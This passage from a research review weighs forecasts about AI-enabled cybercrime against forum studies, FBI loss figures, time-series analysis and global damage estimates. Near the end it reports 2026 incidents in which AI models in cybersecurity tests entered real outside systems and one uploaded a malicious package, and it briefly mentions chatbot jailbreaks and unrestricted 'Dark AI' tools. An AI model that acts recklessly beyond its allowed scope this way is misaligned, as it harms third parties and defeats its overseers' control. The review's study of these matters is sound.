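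The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, deals with that conflict by describing harmful conduct without naming technologies. Marotta and Madnick compared its articles with more than 70 AI-related incidents from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that its fraud article could cover deepfake scams and its article on intimate images could cover fake pornography. Chatbots that give dangerous advice fit the convention's articles much less well. Feral algorithms would also be a problem, because the articles on fraud and illegal access assume a human with intent.

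Their numerical ratings are less reliable than this comparison. They rated the treaty "highly effective" against deepfake scams (10 points) but only "moderately effective" against phishing (6 points). Both categories got the same marks for legal coverage and geographical reach. Deepfake scams scored higher because they were more common and more complex, neither of which makes the treaty more effective.

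The convention would supply some of the infrastructure Treleaven wanted, including 24-hour contact points and powers to preserve data quickly. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. As of 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States has not signed.

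Some governments already want to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention through a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China proposes making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia proposes an offence of criminal AI use and a catch-all for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. A catch-all would cover any new technology, but its vagueness would leave people unsure what it forbids, and a government could use it against critics. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the conduct or where existing treaties cover it. Britain wants states to show first that the convention is insufficient and that other international agreements leave a real gap. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether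 to negotiate a protocol.

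## How was it received, and has the surge arrived?

The paper seems to have attracted little academic debate. At least two later studies cite it, but neither tests its argument. Do and Selvadurai draw on it for background, and Hughes and colleagues mention it once, as one of seven theoretical works in a field they call "largely speculative".

They also criticize laboratory studies in which researchers trick a chatbot into writing malicious code, arguing that what a well-funded laboratory can do is a poor guide to what ordinary criminals find worth doing. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also wanted to get beyond forecasting, and they cited the crime ratings from UCL's 2019 workshop as their example of a forecast.

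Other specialists share Treleaven's expectation. Aiken (2026), in *The cyberpsychology of AI-enabled cybercrime*, describes a threat that "grows in scale and harm" as criminal tools become easier to acquire and use. Researchers could check this by looking at what offenders tell one another.

### Inside the forums

Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it). They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software grouped these into 122 topics, and the team followed 11 that concerned AI. Two of the researchers read about 3,200 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and about 2,600 that a language model picked out as relevant. One of the two also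 read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The random sample was essential because the language model disproportionately selected long threads about vibe coding, which would have made the practice look far more common than it was.

The researchers found a lot of curiosity about AI but little change in hacking. Beginners got less from AI than from the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums, partly because they could not tell when the AI's code was wrong. Skilled programmers saved time, though often on legal jobs and hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new security flaw or build meaningfully better malware. Sellers advertised "Dark AI" products such as WormGPT as chatbots for criminals, but many users found them disappointing. The apparent makers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

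AI made more difference to work that was already repetitive. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run social media bots and write to the targets of romance scams. One seller of sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a deepfaked face. Another offered fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or 90 for $75.

More output did not always mean more profit. Search-engine spammers were losing visitors to chatbots and to Google's AI summaries, and some romance scammers thought that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead. Treleaven's causal argument left out the possibility that each fake may earn less when everyone can produce them cheaply.

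AI companies' safeguards also helped. After late 2024, a trick for getting round a mainstream chatbot's restrictions usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues' advice to industry, policymakers and police is therefore "don't panic". They consider AI-assisted harassment, especially of women, more urgent than AI's effects on traditional cybercrime.

A later version of the study adds threads up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's model Claude for programming, much as legitimate firms did. They used it mainly for routine code, and beginners still complained that they got nothing useful from it. Some members also used AI agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Some finished a program with AI but found no way to make money from it. The researchers suggest that AI may affect crime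 most through the job market, if layoffs push skilled programmers into fraud.

Anyone can join these forums, which limits what researchers can learn from them. The study excludes organised crime groups and state hackers, and it has no data from invitation-only forums or private chats. Offenders with a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would soon lead to guides and services for sale, as earlier methods did.

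That reply is weaker for AI than for older tools. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Criminals who can subscribe to a mainstream product do not need a specialist supplier, so they could be using AI even without a criminal market for it.

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal websites, to study discussions from 21 forums, including some closed ones that vet their members. A search covering January to July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 people, and rated about a third of these threads as technically advanced.

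They too found that AI use was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". Members discussed 27 AI products built for crime, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced offenders dismissed several as scams. Members also discussed more serious ideas, including software that coaches scam call-centre staff while they talk to victims, synthetic voices with local accents, and agents that negotiate with ransomware victims. As in the larger study, fraud looked like a more promising use of AI than malware.

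Flare sells intelligence about cybercriminals and would gain from a more alarming result, which makes this one more credible. But the sample is small, and some participants may have been undercover analysts. The sample also ends before the widespread adoption of Claude that Hughes and colleagues observed in 2026.

### Before and after ChatGPT

A surge that criminals do not discuss could still show up in reports of abuse. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for one with an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to data from before an event, then checks whether the numbers jump or the trend changes afterwards. Their event was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and their model was:

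weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the earlier trend. "After release" equals 0 before the release date and 1 after it, so β₂ measures the jump at that date. β₃ measures any change in the trend.

They used two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects the internet addresses of machines that system administrators report for attacks, spam and other abuse. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

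Reports to AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million a week, about 24% above the level the earlier trend predicts. Reports to Chainabuse jumped by 722 a week, or about 76%. Both jumps were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them. AbuseIPDB reports then levelled off. Weekly Chainabuse reports grew faster than before, but this change was no longer significant once Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for each week's tendency to resemble the last.

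There are several reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jumps. Dupont and colleagues found criminals still experimenting with AI more than two years later, so it would be odd if AI had increased abuse by a quarter almost at once. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in November 2022, which may have made people quicker to suspect and report fraud. The AbuseIPDB data run from January 2022 to October 2023 and include only one December, directly after the release, so a seasonal rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

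Both databases would also grow if more people reported crimes, even if crime stayed level. The study makes no comparison with a type of abuse that AI could not affect, though one would have helped. Luu and Samuel themselves urge caution about inferring cause.

### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the losses reported to it each year, mostly by victims in the United States. The totals for 2024 and 2025 appear in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, and the earlier ones come from the FBI's annual reports.

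| Year | Reported losses | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Losses grew by an average of 43% a year in the three years to 2022 and by 27% a year in the next three. The dollar increase was larger in the second period, when annual losses rose by $10.6 billion, compared with $6.8 billion over the first. The steep rise began before the public had generative AI, but this comparison cannot show what would have happened without it. Without AI, growth might have slowed even more after the pandemic, which had moved much of daily life online.

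The FBI first gave AI its own section in the report for 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). There were 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year, so AI would explain only about a fifth of the rise even if it had caused all the AI-related losses.

SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. The figure may well be too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing email. But it covers schemes "referencing AI", according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, so it may also include cases where the victim only suspected AI, or where AI made no difference to the outcome.

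Fraud accounted for about 85% of reported losses in 2025, and both forum studies found AI more useful for fraud than for hacking. The FBI's figures are therefore consistent with AI having an effect, but they cannot measure it.

### Why global estimates disagree

Worldwide figures are even less useful. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and found that published figures range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Some cover only stolen money, while others add repairs, security spending or lost business. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers.

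The biggest differences come from stretching limited data to cover the whole world. For example, Lukosiute and colleagues show how to turn the FBI's 2024 total into a global estimate. They assume that one victim in ten reports the crime, and that losses grow in line with the size of the economy:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

If nine victims in ten reported the crime, the answer would be only about $70 billion. A single uncertain assumption changes the result ninefold.

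The research institute RAND produced three much-cited estimates in 2018 of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two come from models of how much attackers could destroy, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The second model treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The third starts from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, and assumes that whole industries lose a share of revenue similar to what the victims lost. Its result would be more than a fifth of the world economy.

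Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They prefer surveys that ask a broad sample of people or firms about their losses, since these include victims who never went to the police. But the estimate still depends heavily on judgement. A British survey recorded only each firm's most disruptive incident, so they tripled that cost to allow for the rest. Their estimate of $200 billion for individuals' losses is based on a 2020 American survey, done before ChatGPT existed. UNICRI cites an estimate for scams that is more than twice as high, at $442 billion.

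If AI increased cybercrime by 20%, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year, which would still be too small to detect within that interval. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in captured malware and changes in the number of people working in fraud operations.

### Software as the offender

Individual incidents support Treleaven's bolder forecasts more than the totals do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Hughes and colleagues note that the hackers used AI to run existing open-source tools on a larger scale rather than to invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate, and outside researchers questioned whether the attack was 90% autonomous. Dupont and colleagues called Anthropic's report thorough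 but noted that the AI's false statements had hindered the hackers.

People chose the targets, however much of the work the AI did, so the campaign fits Treleaven's forecast of more espionage better than his idea of algorithms as independent criminals.

The break-ins of 2026 come closer to that idea. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal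 anything.

Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported one in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported more in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The Claude models partly match what Treleaven called feral algorithms, because nobody meant them to attack real organisations. But the testers had asked them to attack something, and human error had left the connection open. The incidents still show that ordinary commercial developers can already build software that does things nobody intended and that would be crimes if a person did them knowingly.

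### The forecasts and the evidence

The last forecast in this table is the paper's central claim. The others come from Treleaven's talk.

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use generative AI to write programs | Common on open forums since January 2026, mainly for routine code | Correct |
| Criminals use deepfakes for deception, extortion and attacks on reputations | Forum members sell fake nudes and use cloned voices to deceive customers | Largely correct, scale unknown |
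| Cyberattacks become more expensive | Average loss per FBI complaint rose about 7% in 2025, but this mixes attacks with fraud | Unclear |
| AI makes botnets more sophisticated | Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI for managing botnets | No sign on open forums |
| The dark web undergoes "a major expansion" | Some crime forums complain of falling traffic, but this is not a count of the whole dark web | Unsupported |
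| States spy more and collaborate more with criminals | State-sponsored hackers used AI in 2025, but one case is not a trend | Unclear |
| Companies trick customers more often | Neither the forum studies nor the FBI totals measure lawful sales practices | Untested |
| Algorithms commit crimes that nobody intended | AI models broke into real systems during tests in 2026 | Partly correct |
| AI and other new technologies greatly increase cybercrime | FBI-reported losses doubled from 2022 to 2025, after nearly tripling from 2019 to 2022 | Losses rose, AI's share unknown |
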